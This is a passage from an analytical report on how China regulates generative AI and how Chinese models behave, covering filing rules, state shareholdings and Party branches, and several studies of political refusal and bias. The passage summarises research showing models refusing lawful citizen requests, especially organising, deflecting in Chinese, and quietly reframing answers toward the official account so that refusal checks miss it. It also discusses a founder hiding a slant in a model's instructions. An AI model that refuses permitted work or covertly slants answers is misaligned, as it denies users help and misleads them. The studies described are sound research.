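When the Measures came out, officials explained them in a question-and-answer document. They cited Xi Jinping's instructions to encourage innovation while guarding against risk, and said generative AI had already caused problems with false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and discrimination. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, also gave fraud as a reason for the rules.

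These concerns explain many of the detailed rules. Under the standard, a developer needs people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. It must let users stop it from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu. A service suitable for children must let guardians limit how long children use it, and may not sell children things they are too young to buy. Other services must keep children out. Every service needs a way for users to complain and a deadline for handling complaints.

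Separate rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Merits & Tree's summary, providers may not design a companion to replace real relationships or encourage dependence, and they may not exploit a user's age or illness to get money. A company also cannot escape liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

It would be wrong to treat these protections as a pretext, since many would be welcome in any country. A user whose elderly father bought useless pills from a digital salesman may care much more about them than about what a chatbot says about the Party. But the standard gives more weight to political risks and discrimination. It requires at least 50 test questions for each of these risks, compared with 20 for privacy or harm to health, and only these risks require keywords and refusal tests. Law scholar Mimi Zou and co-author Lu Zhang also describe the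 Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of content.

Users can take part only by complaining. They have no vote on the 31 risks and can't always read the rules. CSET found in December 2025 that China's standards body often delayed publishing new AI safety standards for months. CSET had still not found the full text of two related standards on training data, which the authorities had finalised in April.

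### Models the rules don't reach

Article 2 of the Measures covers services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The standard likewise defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface.

A company can therefore build a model, use it internally and never file it. If High-Flyer traded with an unreleased DeepSeek model, for example, neither document would require anyone to test its answers. Data and finance laws would still apply. A developer might screen the training data anyway, to make it easier to turn the model into a public service later.

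Neither document sets separate conditions for publishing a model's parameters. Anyone who offers a downloaded open-weight model to the Chinese public must comply with the rules, but a user who runs it in Berlin does not have to. The standard does regulate models that companies install on customers' phones in China. Providers must activate these services through official channels, screen their output with keywords and keep safety logs. Apple and Samsung, among others, had completed filings for their phone services by July 2026. A model downloaded from the internet has no provider to update its keywords or collect its logs.

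Neither document requires DeepSeek to give foreign users the model it filed in China. It could publish a version without the political tuning, but keeping two versions would cost money, and the less restricted one could easily get back into China and cause trouble for Liang. If DeepSeek publishes the version it tuned for the Chinese test, the user in Berlin gets the restrictions too. If she notices them, she may retrain the model to remove them.

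## What tests of Chinese models show about state influence

Chinese models mostly behave as one would expect from the content rules. They refuse or avoid many questions about Chinese politics and are especially likely to refuse to help people organise. It is harder to show that the rules cause this behaviour, because Chinese developers also use different training data and make their own choices.

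### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models, four of them Chinese. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

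When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five foreign models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama, refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Some replies were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%, and false answers can also result from a lack of information rather than state influence.

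Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models might simply be less capable or more likely to refuse questions in general. On the thirty questions about less sensitive topics, which the government lets people discuss in public, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. Pan and Xu also considered whether the models had merely learned from censored Chinese text, in which case one would expect them to refuse mainly in Chinese. The Chinese models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since censored text could also affect what a model says in English.

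These figures are a poor guide to current refusal rates. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year.

### The same request in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They first made the usual comparison between countries, using requests to help an authoritarian ruler (to rig an election, for example) and non-political requests of similar harmfulness. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. This could easily be chance, because the comparison included only eight models. Randomly shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among them would produce a difference at least this large about 24% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

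Their main experiment gets round this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and nonviolent activities, and varied three things:

- **The place.** The request named two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy, or two invented towns.
- **The activity.** The citizen wanted to organise other people, for instance in a petition, strike or boycott, or to research and write something alone.
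- **The side.** The citizen supported or opposed the government's policy.

The rest of the wording stayed the same. For example, a request about minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan also appeared with Lyon and Marseille, and with the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. The table shows how often the models refused in English. The four Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

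| Requests | Four Chinese models | Four American models | Two small open-weight models (Llama and Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusals by 62 points, compared with 27 points when the request involved organising and 15 when it opposed the government. Kimi, for example, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

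American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. The reason may be the user's safety, since organising a march is riskier in Guangzhou than in Lyon.

### Why refuse a rally in favour of the government?

The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 23.6% of requests to write something supportive without organising anyone. Neither training to flatter the government nor general caution easily explains this gap, since a model trained only to flatter should help with a pro-government rally, and a cautious model has little reason to refuse if the rally is lawful.

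Earlier research on Chinese social media helps explain the refusals. In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Rulers can learn from criticism what is going wrong. Even a friendly crowd is dangerous to them, because its members learn how many others will turn out and may gather again for a different cause.

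Liu and colleagues also included twelve requests with no political content, such as a charity book drive for a library. Organising raised the Chinese models' refusals of these by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse requests that involve organising explains little of the pattern. In the American models, organising raised refusals by about 7 points when the citizen supported the government and 22 when the citizen opposed it, which looks like ordinary caution about unrest. In the Chinese models, the increases were 30 and 24 points, so organising raised refusals at least as much when the citizen supported the government.

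The averages also show that the Chinese models are much less selective than human censors. Half of the requests about China involved no organising, and many of these were for research that one person would do alone. The models refused 86.1% of all requests about China, so even if they refused every request to organise, they must have refused at least 72% of the rest. By the same arithmetic, they refused about 40% or more of the requests to organise people in foreign or fictional places, where the Chinese government has little to fear.

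The models therefore single out organising much as the state does, but they do so in foreign politics too, and in China they refuse most political tasks of any kind. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may build models that refuse too much because they expect more trouble for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal.

The models can distinguish criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them only to classify the requests, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo criticism as involving no mobilisation. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests, all of them about political organising in China.

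### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the effect of the place fell from 62 points to about 20.

Part of the reason is that the models declined less obviously in Chinese, where 23% of their answers to political requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. A model might recommend an official complaints office, or give advice so heavily qualified that it was little use. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the effect of the place grew in Chinese but remained smaller than in English.

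An auditor who counts only refusals will therefore underestimate how restricted these models are in Chinese, the language most of their users in China presumably use. The 23% figure is provisional because two AI reviewers sorted the Chinese answers and the researchers have not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

Chinese models are not always freer in English than in Chinese. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko takes this as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to show that. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, also failed any answer that did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, even if it was carefully neutral.

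### Answers that leave out the subject

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that censors had suppressed elsewhere. On 12 topics, DeepSeek's service returned an error message or a blank. On another 72, about 11%, the topic appeared in the reasoning, but none of its keywords appeared in the final answer. Neither happened with 20 control topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

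The 72 answers mostly concerned sharp criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action, which fits the pattern Liu and colleagues found. However, counting keywords is a crude method, since an answer can discuss a topic without using the keywords.

In Qiu and colleagues' test, only 2% of the topics produced an outright block, far below the 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Pan and Xu counted apologies as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank responses as blocks. Qiu and colleagues also asked for a comment on a "social issue", a request that may have been easier to answer evasively.

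Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, to see how it would answer. R1's own answers often lacked words that V3's included, such as "transparency", "fact" and "objective". R1 also used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers associate with the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. Its use of those two words is weaker evidence of propaganda, because they are just as common in company reports.

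### From refusing to reframing

A model can also answer fluently while accepting the official account, which is harder to notice than a refusal or a deflection. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for such answers in nine models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. Using 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, they collected 21,708 responses. One model described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

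The clearest change was across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A search for typical refusal phrases found less than 5% of the reframed answers, so someone who checked only for refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open.

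The rules give developers a reason to reframe answers rather than refuse, since a model that refuses too many permitted questions fails the national standard's test. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the change, and the four models also differ in size and design. The typical answer also grew about fourfold over the same period, which may have left more room for the official account.

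Chinese models promoted the official account in 12.9% of their responses and the two foreign models in 4.0%. The gap was much wider for sensitive pictures than for harmless ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers relied mainly on an AI judge, and a second AI judge found a smaller gap in the same direction. With only nine models, the overall gap was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In a sample of 200 responses, both judges also missed more than half of those that most of the human experts would have flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

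### Whether regulation is the cause

Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all concede that their studies do not prove that regulation causes these patterns. Chinese and American models have different regulators, but they also differ in their training data, their design and the choices of the companies that built them, and comparing countries cannot separate these influences. The experiment with place names shows that a model treats China differently from France, but not who or what caused this.

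Training data is the most serious rival explanation. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, reports that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of bias from censored text in every model tested.

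The Chinese state also influences the models by controlling the media they learn from. Unlike regulation, this influence affects OpenAI's models as well as DeepSeek's. It also gives no official the power to stop a particular decision by Liang, so it is close to useless as a check on founders.

There is more direct evidence of regulation's influence, although it comes from the regulator. Pan and Xu cite a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the CAC said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and DeepInsight Technology had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

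The ChatGLM result supports the same conclusion. The version Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain the difference.

Regulation very probably explains part of this behaviour. The rules require it, officials test for it, and the refusals are concentrated on the subjects the rules name. How much it explains is unknown. A better test would compare one company's model just before and just after its engineers prepared it for filing, but only the company and perhaps the CAC would have both versions.

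### Filters in the service, restrictions in the weights

A user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell whether it comes from the model's parameters (its weights) or from a filter or standing instruction in the developer's service.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a filter that researchers found by accident while testing models on company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used Moonshot's own interface. It answered all of them when they sent identical requests to the same Moonshot system through another company, so the model itself was evidently not the source of the refusals.

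Mentions of Chinese leaders were the main trigger for refusals in this test. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, at 0.08% of the Chinese models' attempts, but an analyst who wanted Moutai's profit margin would not have known why the model refused.

Restrictions in a model's weights remain when someone runs it outside the developer's service. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly but that three American models did not flag as harmful. They also wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 gave restricted answers to every question on 66 of the topics, and to two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the least restricted topic.

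In the larger set, 97% of these answers were stock statements in favour of the Chinese government rather than refusals, and R1 gave them without writing out any reasoning first. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 restricted nearly all of its answers in Chinese, compared with 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

Other DeepSeek models restricted their answers much less often. V3 gave restricted answers to about 13% of the larger set when the researchers ran it on Microsoft's cloud service. DeepSeek had also published six smaller models trained on R1's output, and none of them gave restricted answers to more than 0.3% of the set. So when a founder publishes a model, the restrictions don't always come with it.

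In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched inside models for patterns of activity that one model has and another lacks. In a small Qwen model and a later DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they found a pattern associated with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening or weakening it changed how the models answered sensitive questions. They also found a comparable pattern for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. No American law required Meta to put it there, so a national slant in a model's weights does not prove that a government ordered it.

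A small test suggests that a hosted service can both loosen a model's restrictions and add new ones. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared Kimi K2 Thinking's published weights with Moonshot's international chatbot. The published model kept close to the government's positions. The chatbot, which could search the web, sometimes gave balanced answers and cited Human Rights Watch. On other questions it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The researchers asked each question only three times, so the results are examples and don't measure how often each behavior occurs.

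The CAC can order Moonshot to change a filter in its service, but the filter affects only people who use that service. A restriction in the model's weights is also present in every copy that people run elsewhere.

### What open weights take away from both controllers

The American company Perplexity retrained its copy of R1 to remove the restrictions and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,000 questions and found none of the restricted answers that R1 had given.

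Neither Liang nor the CAC has the authority to correct that version, which limits their ability to impose a slant on it or to repair a dangerous fault.

Perplexity decides what to correct in R1-1776, its version of DeepSeek's R1, and users have to trust its choices. Removing restrictions does not make a model accurate. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

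Most people who build on a Chinese model have less money and less reason to retrain it thoroughly. Colville and colleagues tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5 with support from Japan's economy ministry. When they asked about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer said that the model was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models, and found some of the Chinese government's framing in all of them. They attribute this partly to the cost of retraining.

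Open weights therefore let outsiders correct a model more often than outsiders do so. They may be more useful for inspection. Jiralerspong and Bricken could not have looked inside a model that its developer kept private, and neither they nor Naseh and colleagues needed DeepSeek's permission. Under the four-part test, published weights help outsiders find out what a founder has done to a model, but not what standing instructions and filters the founder's own service uses.

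### Favour towards the founder

All these experiments measure deference to the state. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* groups earlier research into studies of refusals, of how favourably models describe political figures, and of the internal processes that spread political alignment. None of the studies described here measures whether a Chinese model favours its developer or founder.

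Researchers could easily design such a test by using the method of Liu and colleagues and changing only the company's name. They might ask a DeepSeek model to summarise a customer's complaint against DeepSeek, then the same complaint against Moonshot, and see whether the first summary was milder. They could do the same with Liang and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. They would also have to test models from unrelated companies, because a difference might only reflect press coverage of each man.

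This would be a start, though it would catch an open preference more easily than a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed tendency to serve one person that appears only in particular circumstances. The state's success in getting a model to recite the official position on Taiwan is no evidence about whether the model also favours Liang's business interests.

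## State shareholdings and Party branches inside the companies

An engineer or a director may know what a founder has ordered even if no outside test of the model would reveal it. The Chinese state can keep such people inside a private company in two ways. It can buy a special management share, a stake of about 1% that usually comes with a board seat. The Communist Party can also organise its members among the employees into a branch.

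The best-known special shares are in media and internet businesses, including one of ByteDance's, not AI start-ups. Party branches are much more common, but private companies seem to give most of them little formal power.

### Where the special share comes from

Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) traces the idea to a 2013 reform proposal by Xi Jinping. A state fund would hold a small stake in a large media company, which could then take private and foreign money while the government kept some control. The plan was partly a way for the state to give up majority holdings. Officials later used the same device to take stakes in companies the state had never owned.

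The legal basis is a CAC regulation that took effect in June 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Anyone who provides news online needs a licence, and under Article 6, providers that meet certain conditions "shall be subject to a special management share system". The article leaves the details to later CAC rules and doesn't mention a 1% stake, a board seat or a veto, so the rights attached to a share depend largely on each company's charter.

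The regulation caps fines at 30,000 yuan (about $4,500), which is too little to trouble a large internet company. The licence matters much more because it lasts three years, the CAC can refuse to renew it, and a company has to go back to the regulator if its shareholders or its editor-in-chief change. A company that depends on a news app for its income therefore has a strong reason to accept a state shareholder.

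"News" in the regulation means reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military and foreign affairs, and other public matters. A chatbot that summarises the day's events might count as providing news. A company that only sells access to a language model probably doesn't need a news licence, which may be why the state has not used special shares more widely in AI.

### The director at ByteDance's unit

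In April 2021, a state-owned company called WangTouZhongWen registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology (Yang and Goh, 2021). Three state entities own WangTouZhongWen, including a fund backed by the CAC. The ByteDance unit, since renamed Beijing Douyin Information Service, holds some of the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao.

The state paid 2 million yuan for its 1% stake in the ByteDance unit, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The unit was raising its registered capital to 200 million yuan at the time, so the state bought its stake at face value. The national AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for about 0.28% of DeepSeek. The two companies are not directly comparable, but the low price of the ByteDance stake suggests that neither side saw the deal mainly as an investment.

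As part of the deal, an official named Wu Shugang joined the unit's board, the South China Morning Post reported. Wu had worked for the CAC and had experience of monitoring online commentary. Sayari quotes a Financial Times account of the unit's charter, which gives him a say over:

- business strategy and investment plans
- any merger or acquisition
- how the company divides its profits
- the group's top three executives and their pay, on which he has a vote

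Wu, a government official, joined Zhang Fuping, ByteDance's Party secretary and editor-in-chief, on the unit's board. The 2017 regulation makes an editor-in-chief responsible for all news content and requires the company to register the appointment with the regulator.

Sayari writes that special shares can bring "outright veto power", but the only powers it lists for Wu are to discuss and to vote. Kuaishou, a rival video company, denied in 2022 that its own state shareholder had a veto. Still, a director from the body that renews the company's licence may not need a veto, since his colleagues know what an objection from him could lead to.

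It is also unclear how far Wu's influence extends beyond Douyin and Toutiao. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact* says that the stake is a condition of holding Chinese media licences and does not affect business outside China, and that none of the parent company's five directors is an official. TikTok had good reason to play down the stake when American politicians wanted to ban the app, but the company register does show that the stake is in the Chinese unit, not the parent.

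ByteDance told Yang and Goh that the unit "only relates to some" of its Chinese video and information platforms. It said this two years before launching the Doubao chatbot, so the statement doesn't show whether Wu has any say over Doubao.

The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* dates the agreement on the stake to late 2019, and Trump did not order the sale of TikTok until August 2020. These dates cast doubt on press reports, relayed by Sayari, that the state bought the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale.

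ByteDance still faced ordinary regulation despite the state's board seat. In September 2025, Beijing's internet regulator summoned ByteDance's Toutiao for undermining the "online ecosystem", according to MLex's *ByteDance's Jinri Toutiao pledges tighter oversight after China rebuke* (2025). Toutiao set up a task force and promised stricter rules for its list of trending stories. Evidently the state's director had not prevented the problem, and officials still had to reprimand the company publicly to deal with it.

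### Similar stakes elsewhere

The state has bought into units of at least four other internet companies:

| Company | Unit | State investor | Date | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng | CAC-backed fund | April 2020 | Right to appoint one of three |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou | Beijing's state broadcaster | Late 2022 | Shi Yesen |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler | CAC-backed fund | January 2023 | Zhou Mo |
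| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | CAC-linked company | October 2023 | Not named |

Chinese company records do not label special shares. Sayari, which sells software for searching such records, looks for a stake of about 1%, a state owner somewhere up the ownership chain, and a new director with no earlier connection to the company. It identifies some directors by matching names. One director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, which suggests they are the same person but could be a coincidence.

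Weibo's annual report for 2025 shows that the state investor still holds its 1% of the unit, and four employees of Weibo or its parent company hold the rest. The unit cannot get a licence for online video because it is neither wholly state-owned nor state-controlled. A special share evidently does not make a private company count as a state one, and the company still cannot get some licences even after it has accepted a state director.

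### Three kinds of state money

It helps to separate three kinds of government investment in AI companies, because news reports often call any government stake in a technology company a golden share.

| | Special management share | Small voting stake | Passive fund capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1% of ByteDance's Douyin unit | The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek | Eighteen government bodies' 18.1% of Moonshot |
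| How the state holds it | Directly, in the unit with the licences | Directly, in the company | Through funds and partnerships |
| What it brings | A director, with powers set out in the charter | Votes and a shareholder's right to information | A share of the profits |
| Who acts for the state | The director | The state fund | Usually a fund manager |

The investor's name alone does not show whether a state shareholding carries special rights. The CAC-backed fund that invested in Weibo's unit has also invested in two AI companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk, and in a trucking app, but Yang and Goh mention no special rights attached to those investments.

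The size of a state shareholding can also be a misleading measure of oversight. The state's interest in Moonshot is eighteen times its 1% stake in the Douyin unit, but only the Douyin stake comes with a named official who can attend board meetings.

Investors who are passive now may not stay that way. Lin and Puchniak, in *Institutional Investors in China*, write that the Party designed China's institutional investors and controls them directly and indirectly. In principle, officials could tell several funds how to vote on the same resolution. That would achieve little at DeepSeek, where Liang's company casts the votes of the investors' partnerships. It might matter more at Zhipu, where no single person has a majority.

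Small voting stakes don't guarantee the state success either. In *Overlooked Reality of Shareholder Activism in China*, Zhou, Zhang and Puchniak (2025) studied shareholder campaigns to change how companies were run. National state-controlled investors failed in more than half of their campaigns against private companies. Overall, state-controlled activists had no statistically significant advantage over private ones. In one case, a private company used illegal tactics to defeat a state investor, and the investor went to court.

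These were open contests, so they leave out any company that gave way after a telephone call. But the results are evidence against the assumption that every company with a state shareholder does what that shareholder wants.

### How a Party branch works

Chinese company law requires a company to allow a Party organisation where the Party's constitution calls for one, and to provide the "necessary conditions" for its activities. The Party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three full Party members. The founder has no right to refuse, but the law does not give the Party organisation a seat on the board or a vote at shareholders' meetings.

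The branch's members elect a secretary, subject to approval by a higher Party committee. A company with many Party members may have a Party committee with several branches under it. Members pay dues, and the company commonly provides a room, money and some working time.

MacroPolo's *Party Committees in China's Private Sector* lists four typical activities of these committees: studying Party policy, monitoring whether the company follows it, preparing members for leadership, and passing messages between officials and the company during a crisis. It cites no sources for the list, though none of the activities is surprising.

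The share registers of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax cannot show whether a company has a Party branch or who leads it, because a branch owns no shares. The legal duty regarding branches very probably applies to all four, since about one Chinese adult in eleven belongs to the Party. At that rate, a company with a hundred employees would have about nine Party members.

Founders are often not Party members. WireScreen found only seven members in a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. A founder who isn't a member cannot vote in the company's Party branch or serve as its secretary, though the secretary and voting members may all be the founder's employees.

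Pressure on private companies to have a Party branch has grown. In December 2019, the Party's Central Committee and the government called on them for the first time to set up internal Party committees. According to Glass Lewis, the securities regulator's 2018 governance code also requires companies listed in mainland China to establish Party organisations. If that requirement still stands when DeepSeek and Zhipu list in Shanghai, it will apply to both, but not to MiniMax's Cayman parent, which trades in Hong Kong.

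### What companies wrote into their charters

The most detailed evidence on the Party's formal power comes from company charters. In 2015 the Party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, and officials later circulated a template with ten provisions. Some were symbolic, such as a reference to the Party's constitution. The strongest required the board to consult the Party committee before making important decisions.

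The policy did not apply to private companies, but 5.9% of the private non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had adopted at least one provision anyway, compared with about 90% of the state-owned ones. These figures come from *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021), which searched the 2015 to 2018 disclosures of all 3,446 listed non-financial companies, state-owned and private, then examined the charters of those that had made changes.

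The table shows how often companies that changed their charters included some of the main provisions.

| Provision | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Managers consult the committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
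| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The 36.6% is 53 private companies, or about 2% of those in the sample. These 53 made a real concession by letting the Party committee comment on major decisions before the directors voted. The others mostly promised to have a committee and pay for its activities.

Lin and Milhaupt interpret most of the private companies' changes as signals of loyalty. Of the companies that made them, 64% had a chief executive or director who had held a fairly senior government or Party post, compared with 47% of the other private companies. After controlling for size, finances and other differences, such a connection raised the probability of a change by nearly three percentage points, about half the overall rate.

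The signalling explanation is plausible but not proven. A former official on the board might propose Party provisions because he believes in them, not because he expects anything in return. A promise that requires little of a company at first may also become useful to officials later.

The average may also understate the Party's role in the leading AI companies. The charters of large private companies looked more like those of state-owned ones, and the data end a year before the 2019 call to private business. But only 16.5% of information technology companies, including state-owned ones, had made any change to their charters, compared with 30.4% of the whole sample.

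Adding Party provisions to a company's charter requires a shareholder vote. In January 2017, Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned company, failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed to add them, and officials temporarily suspended similar votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The Tianjin proposal passed in May. At DeepSeek, such an amendment would need Liang's agreement, so officials would have to persuade or pressure him before a Party committee could get a formal role.

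### A say in decisions, or access to favours?

Matthew Johnson argues in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (2023) that the Party now has a say in private companies of every kind. He says investors seldom hear about the complex Party organisations inside Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group. He thinks the Party's main source of influence is its disciplinary commission, which can investigate and punish members for corruption or disloyalty. On this account, a branch with no formal powers can still matter a great deal, because its members have more to fear from the Party than from their employer.

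Johnson relies on public sources whose accuracy he could not independently verify, and he goes too far in concluding that Chinese companies are "no longer private in any meaningful sense". He also writes that the Party has systematically replaced companies controlled by one person with more manageable structures. DeepSeek is a large exception, since state-linked investors such as China Mobile accepted non-voting stakes in its October 2026 funding round and Liang kept control.

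Alternatively, founders may accept these arrangements because they benefit from them. Earlier studies cited by Lin and Milhaupt link political connections to stock market listings, better results in commercial lawsuits and easier borrowing. The special share at ByteDance's unit came with the licences it needed. In April 2025, state media named DeepSeek as an innovative company eligible for strategic financing and policy support, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*.

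That support has conditions. The Jamestown Foundation reports that companies in major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools, and it expects that companies like DeepSeek will share data and coordinate their research with state priorities. A founder who depends on the state for computing power or contracts will probably listen to officials even if none of them sits on his board.

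The charter of ByteDance's unit gives a state official a part in real decisions, though reports of his appointment describe his powers, not any decision he changed. But for Party branches in private companies, the charters fit the access reading better. Neither arrangement has given companies full protection, as Toutiao's case showed in 2025, and neither protected Ant Group when regulators stopped its stock listing in 2020.

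### What the state can learn from each position

A founder who slanted a model for his own benefit would want to hide the order he gave, the training data used to carry it out and the business that gained. Passive investors would have difficulty finding any of these. The city of Yangzhou, for example, may learn little about Moonshot beyond what a fund manager chooses to report.

A direct shareholder can learn more about a company's finances. The national AI fund could inspect DeepSeek's financial reports and might notice a loan to High-Flyer or an unusually generous contract with another of Liang's companies, but the reports would not show a new standing instruction to the chatbot.

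A director can also ask questions before the company acts. The seat on the ByteDance unit's board gave Beijing "even more sway and insight", according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). Given his powers, Wu probably sees investment plans, acquisitions and executives' pay. A similar director at an AI company might hear about a planned model or a large computing contract months before the public did. But a founder can have an engineer change a few lines of a model's instructions without the board's approval.

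The Party branch is more likely to hear about that, because one of its members may have written the instructions or prepared the training data. She can report to someone who answers to a Party committee outside the company, so of all these positions, hers is most like that of the engineer who is willing to talk.

But she may have good reasons to keep quiet, because the founder decides her pay and promotion, and the branch secretary may be one of his senior managers. A higher committee would probably take an interest quickly if the model criticised the Party. It might care much less if the model recommended the founder's painkillers, especially if his company brought the district jobs and tax revenue.

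Outsiders would have trouble judging how well this channel works. A letter to the American securities regulator, drawing on Lin and Milhaupt's study, argued that Chinese companies should have to disclose which executives also hold posts on the internal Party committee. Without this disclosure, investors may not know whether the person who receives such complaints is independent of the founder. Even if a complaint reached officials, the chatbot's users might never hear about it.

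## Inquiries, exit permits, blocked deals and forced restructuring

Chinese officials can act against a founder even when the state owns no part of the company. They can shut down a product, block a stock listing or stop someone from leaving the country, often within days and without going to court first. Two cases from before the AI boom show how founders respond. In 2026, officials used similar powers on AI companies, mostly to keep technology, staff and data in China.

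### The joke app that ByteDance had to close

Neihan Duanzi was a ByteDance app for sharing jokes and short videos, many of them crude. On 10 April 2018, China's broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close it permanently, saying its content was vulgar and had angered internet users. A day earlier, on officials' orders, app stores had suspended downloads of ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, for three weeks.

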